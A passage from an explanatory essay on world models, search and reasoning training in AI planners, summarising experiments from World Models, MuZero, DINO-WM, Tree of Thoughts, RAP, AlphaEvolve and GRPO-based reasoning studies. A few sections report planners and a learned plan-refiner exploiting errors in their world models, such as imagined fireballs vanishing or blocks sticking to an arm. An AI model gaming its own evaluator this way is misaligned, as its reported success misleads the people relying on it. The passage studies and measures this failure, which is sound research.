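In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained three networks in turn to drive a simulated car. They first recorded 10,000 runs of random driving. A vision network learned to compress each video frame into 32 numbers. A memory network then learned to predict the next frame's 32 numbers from the current ones and the driver's action. Neither network received information about rewards. Finally, an evolutionary algorithm tuned a controller that turned the outputs of both networks into steering, acceleration and braking. The controller had 867 parameters, compared with 4.8 million in the other two networks combined.

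The task counts as solved at an average score of 900. A controller that used only the vision network scored 632, and adding a layer raised its score to 788. The controller without the extra layer scored 906 when it also received the memory network's internal state.

The memory network is a world model, but this car doesn't search. Its controller responds in one step to features that contain information about what is likely to happen next. The world model therefore improved the driving without an evaluator or any comparison of candidates.

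In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber used the memory network as a simulator. They trained a controller to dodge fireballs in the simulator, then tested it in the real video game, where it survived well past the required time.

The Dreamer agents developed this second use. A Dreamer policy learns from experience that the world model generates, then acts without planning. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people playing *Minecraft*. Its developers started the policy from the pretrained world model, trained it to imitate the players, and then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model, without access to the game. This last stage helped most with the hardest steps toward mining a diamond. The world model's features were a better basis for imitation than those of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from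 Google.

### Networks trained inside a hand-written search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches using three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that stands for the current situation. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third, the prediction function, takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy.

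Ordinary code uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation has three steps:

- Starting from the current state, follow actions that have high values so far, that the policy favors, or that earlier simulations seldom tried.
- On reaching an untried action, run the dynamics function and add the predicted state to the tree.
- Use that state's value and the predicted rewards to update the averages for every action on the path.

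MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then chose its move according to how often the simulations had tried each one.

The search also supplies training targets. If 50 simulations try "ahead" 35 times, "left" 10 times and "right" 5 times, training moves the policy toward 70, 20 and 10 percent. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

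The loss adds up the errors in three predictions over the current state and the next five predicted states. It does not require a hidden state to match the real one, so the dynamics function learns only what helps with those three predictions. The world model and the evaluator are therefore partly entangled.

MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program whose search used the games' actual rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MuZero has since influenced work on learning from recorded data, environments with random events and complex action spaces.

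MuZero's training avoids much of the difficulty in the toy model, where a part could improve only through the product of all three. Its reward predictions can improve from the first game, even if the values are poor, because they are trained on their own error. So can its value predictions in board games, where the target is the final result. Only the policy's targets, and part of the value targets in Atari, come from the search.

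In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what search contributes to MuZero. They trained versions that used the full search for only some purposes, on eight tasks that included Go, Atari games and simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100.

| What the full search is used for | Median score |
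|---|---|
| Nothing (training targets come from one step of lookahead) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Setting the policy's training targets | 68.5 |
| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training. Searching after training was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, but it added little elsewhere. Search depth mattered less than one might expect, since agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonable policies for Go and Sokoban.

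Hamrick and colleagues also replaced parts of the trained agents. Replacing the learned world model with the real simulator and allowing more simulations typically raised scores by only about 2 percentage points. Replacing the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, severely reduced performance, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to score all five actions, but an agent that took the highest-scoring action did much worse than the policy alone.

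According to the researchers, the value estimates are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. MuZero's usual search avoids most of these actions because the policy guides it. An evaluator that works well with one selection step can therefore fail with another, however accurate the world model is.

### Scoring a plan by its distance from the goal

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner whose parts had less shared history. Its encoder is DINOv2, a network that had already learned general-purpose features from images. Zhou and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained a predictor on recorded movements, without rewards. The user specifies a goal with a picture, and the planner looks for actions that minimize:

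cost = |predicted features − goal features|²

Nobody trained this evaluator. It is a formula applied to features that developed for describing pictures.

The selection step is also standard code, which runs the cross-entropy method. It samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best evaluator scores, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each kind of environment, such as mazes, block pushing and rope handling. Each planner could then pursue new goals in its own environment without further training.

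JEPA-WM, a planner from 2025, uses the same encoder with a different predictor. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a design that predicts features instead of pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a study of JEPA-WM's design found that predicting features and giving the predictor the actions as input were both key to planning.

Newer systems train more of the parts together. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a planner with only 15 million parameters, whose encoder and predictor learn jointly from pixels. The planner beat DINO-WM on two object-moving tasks and planned up to about 50 times faster. H-JEPA stacks several predictors that work on different time scales, and the upper levels choose subgoals for the lower ones.

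In all these planners, a smaller feature distance to the goal means progress only if that distance reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* includes a proof that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two features describe each state, and the goal is at (0, 0). Outcome A is at (2, 0) and outcome B is at (0, 3), so A is closer. If we halve the second feature everywhere and adjust the predictor to match, its predictions are as good as before, but B is now at (0, 1.5), closer than A.

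Changing the evaluator can have a large effect on how often a planner succeeds. In a task with two rooms, the straight-line distance between features often doesn't account for the wall. With LeWorldModel and the cross-entropy method, the planner reached goals 100 steps away 13 percent of the time when it used this distance, and 73 percent when it used a value function learned from recorded experience. On an arm-reaching task, however, the learned value function lowered success from 99 to 88 percent.

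### Finding the weakest part

A planner's success rate doesn't measure how good its evaluator is. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this by carrying out the candidates that DINO-WM and JEPA-WM had considered, each from the same starting state. It compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates) with the usual one (30 rounds of 300).

The table gives JEPA-WM's results over 144 episodes. In PointMaze, the planner moves a ball through a maze, and in Push-T it pushes a T-shaped block into position. The first three result columns describe candidates from the last round of a single search. The planner carries out an average of the best of these candidates.

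| Task and search | At least one candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds | Planner succeeds with one plan | Planner succeeds with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% | 61.8% | 89.6% |
| PointMaze, usual | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 12.5% | 36.1% |
| Push-T, usual | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 68.1% |

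With the small search, PointMaze plans failed mainly because the evaluator did not select good candidates, while on Push-T most searches found no good candidates. A wider search raised single-plan success on Push-T from 12.5 to 67.4 percent with the same evaluator and world model.

After the wider search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one from the same round. The evaluator may still have helped earlier, when it guided 29 rounds of sampling. Those rounds left similar candidates that its scores could hardly distinguish.

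Replanning searches again after each part of the plan, so the planner can correct earlier mistakes. On PointMaze, replanning with the small search beat a single plan from the wide search, although it evaluated only 1,920 action sequences per episode compared with 9,000. On Push-T, the single wide search was much better.

Zhang and Li applied the distance formula to the candidates' actual outcomes to test whether the formula or the predictor was causing the poor choices. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. For the small search, using actual outcomes cut regret on PointMaze from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the regret there came from the predictor. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, which points to the distance formula. They also trained a new evaluator for each task. Both evaluators ranked a fixed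 set of candidates better than the formula did, but neither raised the planner's success rate.

A perfect world model may not help much either. When Gao and colleagues gave their planner the true dynamics, success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent on the block-pushing task and fell slightly, from 87.7 to 85.5 percent, on a two-room task. As with the block-pushing failures described earlier, the search found no successful candidate in nearly all the two-room failures (86 of 87). When a search did find successful candidates, the evaluator almost always ranked one first.

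Gao and colleagues then went back to the learned world model and improved the candidate action sequences. Their planner retrieved a demonstration with a similar start and goal and sampled new sequences around its actions. A second network, trained on demonstrations, helped score how well the actions suited the start and goal. An automatic check turned these aids off where they seemed unreliable. Success rose to 94.7 percent on the block-pushing task and 99.2 percent in the two rooms, well above the rates with perfect predictions.

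### Plans that exploit the model's errors

Searching for the best predicted outcome also favors actions whose outcomes the model overrates. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in their fireball game. Some controllers learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish, but these tricks didn't work in the real game. When the simulator had very little randomness, its monsters never fired at all. A controller trained there survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the simulator but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player choosing random actions. Adding randomness made the flaws harder to exploit. At the best setting, the controller survived 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

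Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured the same problem in H-JEPA, which improves its plans by gradient descent on the actions. They call the amount by which the model underestimates a plan's cost its optimism:

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

Gradient descent can lower the predicted cost by reducing the true cost or by increasing optimism, the amount by which the prediction falls below the true cost. In a maze, the first 10 steps reduced the average true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the true error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling and optimism had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

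The team then used the same frozen model to rank eight candidates from each of three sources, at 300 points in the maze. Picking at random would find the best candidate 12.5 percent of the time.

| Source of the candidates | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | Model picks the best of eight | True error of the model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
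| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Network trained to propose actions for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model couldn't rank the plans from the long search, but it had some success ranking the others. The recorded actions were the easiest to rank, but they ended farther from the goal because nobody had chosen them to reach it. Liu and colleagues' planner, CriticJEPA, therefore uses the proposal network and takes at most a few gradient steps.

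*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies: keeping predictions short, estimating uncertainty and training with more conservative objectives. Engineers can also collect the failures and retrain the world model on them.

The early steps of the search did help, which matters for gradual training. A network's first internal search would probably be weak, so it might improve on the policy without reaching many of the situations its world model gets wrong. The errors could become more of a problem as the search became more thorough.

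### Learning how to use a world model

People wrote the search procedure in most of these systems, but RP1, which needs only 9 runs of the world model per decision, learned how to improve a plan. It starts with a plan in which every action is zero. The world model predicts where the plan leads, and the evaluator estimates how far that is from the goal. A network then receives the plan, the estimate and the slope of the estimate with respect to each action, and outputs a revised plan. RP1 repeats the process several times with each revised plan as the new starting point.

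During training, the world model and the evaluator stay frozen. Gradients pass back through both of them to the network that revises plans. As in the toy model, gradient descent can build the last part when the other two already work. On the block-pushing task, RP1 succeeded 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the cross-entropy method with the same evaluator. (Doing nothing succeeded 56.0 percent of the time, because some blocks started close enough to their goals.)

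RP1 returns its last revision without comparing it with the earlier ones, so it learned to generate better candidates but not to choose among them. It also learned to exploit errors in its world model. In some imagined plans, the robot's grip missed the block, but the block stuck to the arm anyway. Retraining the world model on RP1's attempts reduced these errors and raised success to 95.0 percent. With a different world model, success rose from 85.3 to 93.3 percent.

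*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Miconi, McKee and colleagues, 2025) left more of the process to training. Its agent is a network with memory that acts in a simple grid world. Before each real attempt at a task, the agent makes three imagined attempts of 30 steps each. It chooses its own actions in these and remembers the attempts afterwards. Only reward from the real attempt counts in training, so the agent has to learn what to try in its imagination and how to use the results.

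In the test task, zombies chase the agent. It has one block, which it can use to kill a single zombie or to break open one of two doors. "Angels" that kill zombies are behind one door, and a cow that doesn't help is behind the other. The agent had never seen zombies, angels and this kind of block together. Over the three imagined attempts, it became more likely to release the angels, and it usually released them in the real attempt.

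The team then changed the reward that the agent received in its imagination when an angel killed a zombie. At the normal reward of 2, the agent released the angels in 86 percent of real attempts. This fell to 61 percent when the imagined reward was 0 and to 25 percent when it was −4. The imagined results therefore influenced the agent's choice, although it must also have had some tendency to release the angels anyway.

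For practical reasons, the agent's imagined attempts during training took place in the real simulator, not in its world model. The team then replaced the simulator with a separately trained world model for the main test, but kept the simulator for the reward experiment. The agent could still use the world model, though less well, mainly because of errors in predicting the next step.

### The connections between the parts

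In each of these systems, engineers made the parts compatible. DINO-WM's predictions and goal have the same format because both use the DINOv2 encoder. MuZero's evaluator works on predicted states because it was trained on them. The world model in Miconi and colleagues' experiment produces observations like those the agent already receives, and a special input indicates whether an attempt is real.

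The surrounding code also keeps imagined states separate from the real one, returns to the starting point for each candidate, and takes no action until the search ends. A network that searched internally would need weights to do the same. Miconi and colleagues' agent had to learn some of this, such as how to carry results from one attempt to the next. But its designers fixed the number of imagined attempts and reset the scene before each one. They also chose training tasks in which the agent scored higher in the real attempt than in its first imagined one.

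The experiments suggest that the parts can be useful together without being very good. More search, frequent replanning or better candidates made up for much of the weakness in an evaluator or a world model. Once rough versions of the parts are connected, improving any of them will often improve performance, which gives gradient descent a gradient to follow.

The connections may be harder to learn when there are more of them. In the toy model, a missing connection acts like a missing part, so a system would soon learn a single one in training but would take far longer to learn three that depend on one another.

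## Language models as predictor and judge in a search program

A single language model can fill several roles in a planner without separate training for each. Depending on the prompt, it can suggest a next step, describe the situation that would follow, or rate that situation. The search program is ordinary code that repeatedly prompts the model, stores its replies and decides which branch to pursue. Because the model reads and writes text in every role, its predictions are already in a form that it can judge, whereas in other planners engineers have to make the predictor's output compatible with the evaluator.

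### One search, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a search program that plays the game using OpenAI's GPT-4.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The program prompts the model for possible next steps, and the model outputs lines such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". The equation is an action, and the list in brackets is the predicted state. The program then prompts the model to rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, using "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The table shows the ratings a perfect judge would give for three possible steps.

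| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Sure: (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible |

The program samples each judgment three times, keeps the five best states and then prompts the model for new steps from each. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might output "10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4 6)", and in the last round "4 × 6 = 24". The model generates the candidates, predicts their results and scores them, while the code compares the scores and keeps track of the branches.

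Yao and colleagues tested several methods on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One answer with written steps | 4.0% |
| Most common of 100 answers with written steps | 9.0% |
| 100 answers with written steps, perfect evaluator | 49% |
| Search that keeps one state per round | 45% |
| Search that keeps five states per round | 74% |

About 60 percent of the answers with written steps had already failed after the first step, for example by starting with "4 + 9". The wider search solved more games than a perfect evaluator could by choosing among 100 finished answers, so judging unfinished answers helped in a way that extra sampling didn't. The same program solved only 19 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5. (Simple code could solve any of these games by trying all 3,888 possible sequences of steps, so the experiment is mainly useful as a test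 of the model's proposals and judgments.)

The team also tried small crosswords, where the program filled in one word at a time and backtracked if the model judged that a remaining clue had become impossible. It got 60 percent of the words right, compared with 20 percent without backtracking and 41.5 percent without dropping the states the model rejected.

The judge was useful on average, but it rejected some correct answers. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda". When the program ignored these rejections, it found complete solutions to three puzzles that it had otherwise failed to solve.

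### A model trained only on text

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) gave the predicted state a more explicit role. Its program, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), runs a Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does. RAP uses one prompt to get possible actions from the language model and another to have it predict the state an action would lead to. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-33B, a model trained only to predict text, without changing its weights.

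In one task, the program had to rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. The table groups the problems by the minimum number of moves they require.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans succeeds | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 search iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

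The model contributed less than these results suggest. Code listed the legal moves, and the model predicted only what each move would change. Code also counted how many goal conditions the predicted state met, and the score combined that count with the probability that the model gave to the move.

On school math problems, the model filled more of the roles in the search. An action was a smaller question, and the next state added the model's answer to that question. The score combined the model's rating of how useful the question was with how often its repeated answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 29.4 percent with one written solution to 48.6 percent with ten search iterations. However, taking the most common answer among ten written solutions gave 46.8 percent. A model trained only on text could therefore fill all these roles well enough for the search to work, but the search was only 1.8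 percentage points more accurate than voting.

### What came after the 2023 programs

Later programs changed the evaluator. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), one successor uses a model to estimate the value of the whole solution so far, while RAP scores individual steps. Another completes the solution from each step and compares the final answer with the correct one, which requires problems with known answers. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) has the model compare two unfinished solutions instead of rating each separately. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) provides general software for building chains, trees and graphs of reasoning steps that can change during a run. Reasoning models, covered in the next section, learn to run much of the loop themselves.

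*From Word to World* (2025) tested how accurately language models predict the next state in text environments. On simulated science tasks, three examples raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 56.8 to 73.1 percent. In a simulated online shop, examples raised models' accuracy only to around 55 percent. Even fairly small models predicted well after training on recorded transitions.

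Good predictions of single steps don't guarantee good plans. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that models identify the next state fairly reliably but do much worse at planning whole procedures. A predicted description can also look nearly right but get a crucial fact wrong. *MemWM* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving the predictor a memory of rules and facts it tends to get wrong.

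### Valuing predicted observations

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of the predictor and the evaluator separately in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. Their main test used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses a command. It gets a reward of 1 if it finishes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability that the current policy will succeed from there.

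The policy, critic and world model all started from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and each had its own added weights. The critic learned to estimate success in this game from the results of real games rather than from text prediction.

At each step, the policy sampled four commands. The world model predicted what the agent would observe after each distinct command, the critic scored the resulting states, and code carried out the command with the highest score. The team kept the policy fixed and ran 274 games with each method.

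| How the agent chose | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Took one sampled command | 54.4% |
| Took the most common of four commands | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from the untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with true next states | 70.4% |

The untrained world model was Qwen3-4B with no training on the game's transitions. Its general knowledge alone raised success by 7.3 points over taking a single command, and training added another 4.7. The training data included many commands that the policy had suggested but not chosen, so it covered the kinds of alternatives whose outcomes the world model had to predict.

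After training, the model exactly predicted 99.7 percent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer. No predictor could have known all of these contents, but a good guess could still help. When one location held the object the agent needed and another didn't, the trained model rated the right location as more likely 81 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the untrained model.

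The remaining errors in these predictions probably lower the success rate only a little. A real next state includes an updated list of available commands, but the world model predicts only the observation, so its predicted states keep the old list. When the team gave the critic the true observation with the old list, success was 65.3 percent, about the same as with the trained world model. Most of the 4-point gap between predicted and true next states therefore seems to come from the outdated list.

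The critic was weak at ranking pairs of commands overall, but did much better when the choice mattered most. The team estimated each command's success rate by playing on from it three times. The critic correctly ranked only 57 percent of the 195 pairs whose estimates differed, but it correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one command led to success all three times and the other never did. In a long game, getting a few decisive choices right can matter more than ranking every pair of similar commands.

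Lookahead also helped better policies, though by less. Using predicted states raised one policy's success rate from 68.9 to 73.9 percent after 24 rounds of training, and from 89.8 to 92.5 percent after 55 rounds.

Gao and colleagues then used the same comparisons to train the policy, in a method called WM-PPO. It gives a comparison more weight if similar comparisons have agreed with the results of real games. After training, the policy acts without the critic or the world model. It completed 87.5 percent of the ALFWorld games, compared with 63.5 percent for a policy trained the ordinary way with about the same amount of real experience. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of simulated science tasks, the figures were 52.9 and 39.3 percent.

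### Which part limits the search

The studies of the generation-verification gap described earlier tested judges on finished answers, but in a tree search judges must also rate unfinished ones. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate the judge must be for tree search to be worthwhile.

In one study, researchers used one language model to write database queries and short programs for math problems. To control the judge's accuracy, they scored each candidate against the correct result, then reversed some of the scores. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates several complete answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

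Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was right 80 percent of the time or less, then improved sharply and overtook re-ranking at about 90 percent. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower.

A judge's errors accumulate over a search. If a search follows a single branch through three decisions and the judge's errors are independent, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time gets all three right 51 percent of the time, and one that is right 90 percent of the time does so 73 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues observed searches that gave a wrong partial program a high score and then explored little else. Keeping several branches, as Tree of Thoughts does, gives the search a chance to recover from such errors.

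The judges available at the time were mostly less than 90 percent accurate. Given a right and a wrong answer, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right one about 76 percent of the time for database queries and 94 percent for school math. Even with a perfect judge, tree search did not always do much better than re-ranking. On the easier set of database questions, success rose from 71.0 percent with re-ranking to 76.2 percent with tree search. On the harder set, it rose from 27.0 to 29.3 percent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

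Search doesn't always need a judge that is 90 percent accurate. Gao and colleagues' critic was far less accurate, yet choosing by its scores clearly helped. Their agent looked only one step ahead and then saw the real result, so it could often recover from a poor choice. The agent also only had to beat a policy that acted without search, whereas Chen and colleagues asked when tree search beats a simpler way of using the same judge.

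In the ALFWorld test, the agent left almost 30 percent of games unfinished even when given the true next states, so the main limit was the critic, the four candidates or the short lookahead. The world model mattered more during training on ScienceWorld. In a simpler version of WM-PPO, success fell from 47.2 to 38.7 percent when the team stopped updating the world model. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the old model predicted badly, and the critic's comparisons became unreliable.

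The team also replaced the world model and critic with a network that scored actions directly. This version reached 46.1 percent, almost as high as the version with an updated world model. On the choices it rated as most important, it favored the successful action 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the other version. In this case, predicting the next state improved the comparisons between actions, but the network achieved most of the benefit without it.

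### Tests and proof checkers as judges

A search program can give its judge much better information by running the candidates. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of database queries that a model had ranked wrongly, and in 25 of them the model had preferred a query that wouldn't run. They added an automatic check for this and showed the judge the results of the queries that did run. On the harder set of database questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge rose from 64.3 to 89.2 percent.

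In some tasks, code can do nearly all the judging. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

- Select an earlier program to improve, along with others that might provide ideas.
- Ask a Gemini language model to propose changes to the code.
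- Run the changed program and calculate its score.
- Store the program and its score for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve doesn't need a world model to predict what each candidate does, because it runs each one. A household robot couldn't test its plans this way, because it can't undo actions such as breaking a plate.

The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of them and improved on it for about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year.

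The quality of the proposals matters more when the judge is reliable. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models. It also needed only thousands of proposals, while the earlier FunSearch, which had smaller models, used millions. Such long searches would probably have been riskier with a learned judge.

Formal proof checkers are also exact judges, but like other automatic tests, they check only what somebody has written down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent months working out the constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that medicine, ecology and social science often have no cheap, clear test of this kind. In those fields, a search program has to rely more on learned judges or slow experiments.

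### What the programmers still supplied

RAP's math experiment is strong evidence that a world model and an evaluator can develop before search. LLaMA-33B acquired usable versions of both by training to predict text, which didn't require it to run a tree search. Gao and colleagues' world model, used without further training, also supports this, but Qwen3-4B had also been trained to follow instructions, and their critic needed rewards.

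The model could also propose candidates, but the loop came from programmers, as in most of the planners in the last section.

In the toy model, once two of the parts work, training has a strong gradient toward the third. Training a language model could benefit in a similar way if the model can predict and judge within the same computation, without separate prompts. These experiments don't test that, because the code passed every result from one prompt to the next.

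Language models can also write the search program themselves. AlphaEvolve sometimes has Gemini write and improve a search algorithm, which then looks for the solution. That algorithm still runs as an ordinary program outside the network. For a model to search without such a program, training would have to teach it when to propose, predict, judge and go back.

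## Reasoning training that puts existing skills together

In a search program, outside code decides when to call the model for a proposal, a prediction or a judgment. Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, can try an approach, check it and switch to another within a single response, without that code. Developers train them to do this largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training might create the ability to search, or it might connect skills the model already had from pretraining.

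### Rewarding only the final answer

During training, the model writes several responses to the same problem, and an automatic checker compares each final answer with the correct one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. Nobody rewards the steps in between. A common algorithm, GRPO, then gives each response an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Each response gets an advantage A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes every token of a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight responses are right, A is +1.73 for each right one and −0.58 for each wrong one. Subtracting the mean reduces noise, as a critic does.

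Suppose that both right responses and three of the six wrong ones include a check of the answer. The advantages of the responses with a check add up to about +1.7, so checking becomes more common, although the reward doesn't depend on it directly. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO strengthens any feature of a response that is more common in successes than in failures on the same problem.

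The method can't strengthen a check that none of the eight responses contains. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The result therefore depends heavily on what the model already does when training begins.

### A search written as text

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might write:

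*30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is too high. To get 32 by multiplying by 4, I need 8 from the other numbers. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. So the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.*

The model proposes an expression, calculates its value, compares it with the target and abandons the attempt. It then works backward from the target to a subgoal. This is internal search because the trained model runs every step and gives an answer only at the end.

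Writing out such a search makes it easier to run. The original numbers stay at the top of the text, so the model can start over without restoring anything, and its failed attempts stay in the text too. In other planners, engineers wrote code to do this bookkeeping.

### Same training, different starting habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose.

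The team used another language model to count four behaviors in the responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the team first trained Llama on a small set of example solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to show particular behaviors.

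| Examples that Llama learned from first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four behaviors | About the same as Qwen or better |
| Solutions showing all four behaviors, all with wrong answers | The same as with the ordinary solutions |

Extra length alone didn't help, and the examples didn't have to reach the right answer. Llama apparently needed to learn the pattern of trying, checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning could make it effective. When the examples showed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

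The team also changed the text Llama was trained on before reinforcement learning. They rewrote math pages from the web as worked solutions, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviors and the other nearly free of them. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if it had been trained on the first set, but improved little if it had been trained on the second.

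These results favor the view that training connects existing skills rather than inventing new ones, but they also give the irreducibility argument some support. Although Llama could do arithmetic, it didn't assemble a good search within 250 training steps when its responses almost never contained one. A part that starts close to zero also grows slowly in the toy gradient model. The search pattern came from Claude's examples or from pages by people who had searched for solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that training would find it without examples.

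### Checking has to be easier than solving

A model gains from a second attempt only if it can tell that the first one failed. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown and on multiplying long numbers. The model was better at checking a Countdown equation than at finding one, but it had little ability to check a multiplication.

On Countdown, reinforcement learning produced longer responses with more attempts and checks. (Gandhi and colleagues' Llama improved much less on the same game, so its plateau may partly reflect how they trained it.) The trained models kept improving when the team let them write 8 to 16 times as much as in training. On multiplication, 16 times as much text raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The team then trained the model on multiplication solutions that included checks and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time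 the responses grew longer, and the model made good use of extra text.

A usable evaluator therefore had to exist before training would build a search around it. Learning from failures also mattered. When Setlur and colleagues removed the part of the update that makes wrong responses less likely, the model tried fewer distinct solutions. They explain that penalizing short failed attempts shifts probability toward longer responses, which may include another check.

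### A signal that gained a new effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked inside a network for what triggers backtracking. They studied the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model, meaning that it was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning.

The team collected 300 of the distilled model's solutions and marked where it backtracked. They ran the base model on the same text and recorded its activations shortly before those points. From these they subtracted its average activations elsewhere in the text to get a direction, a list of numbers they could add to either model's activations while it generated text.

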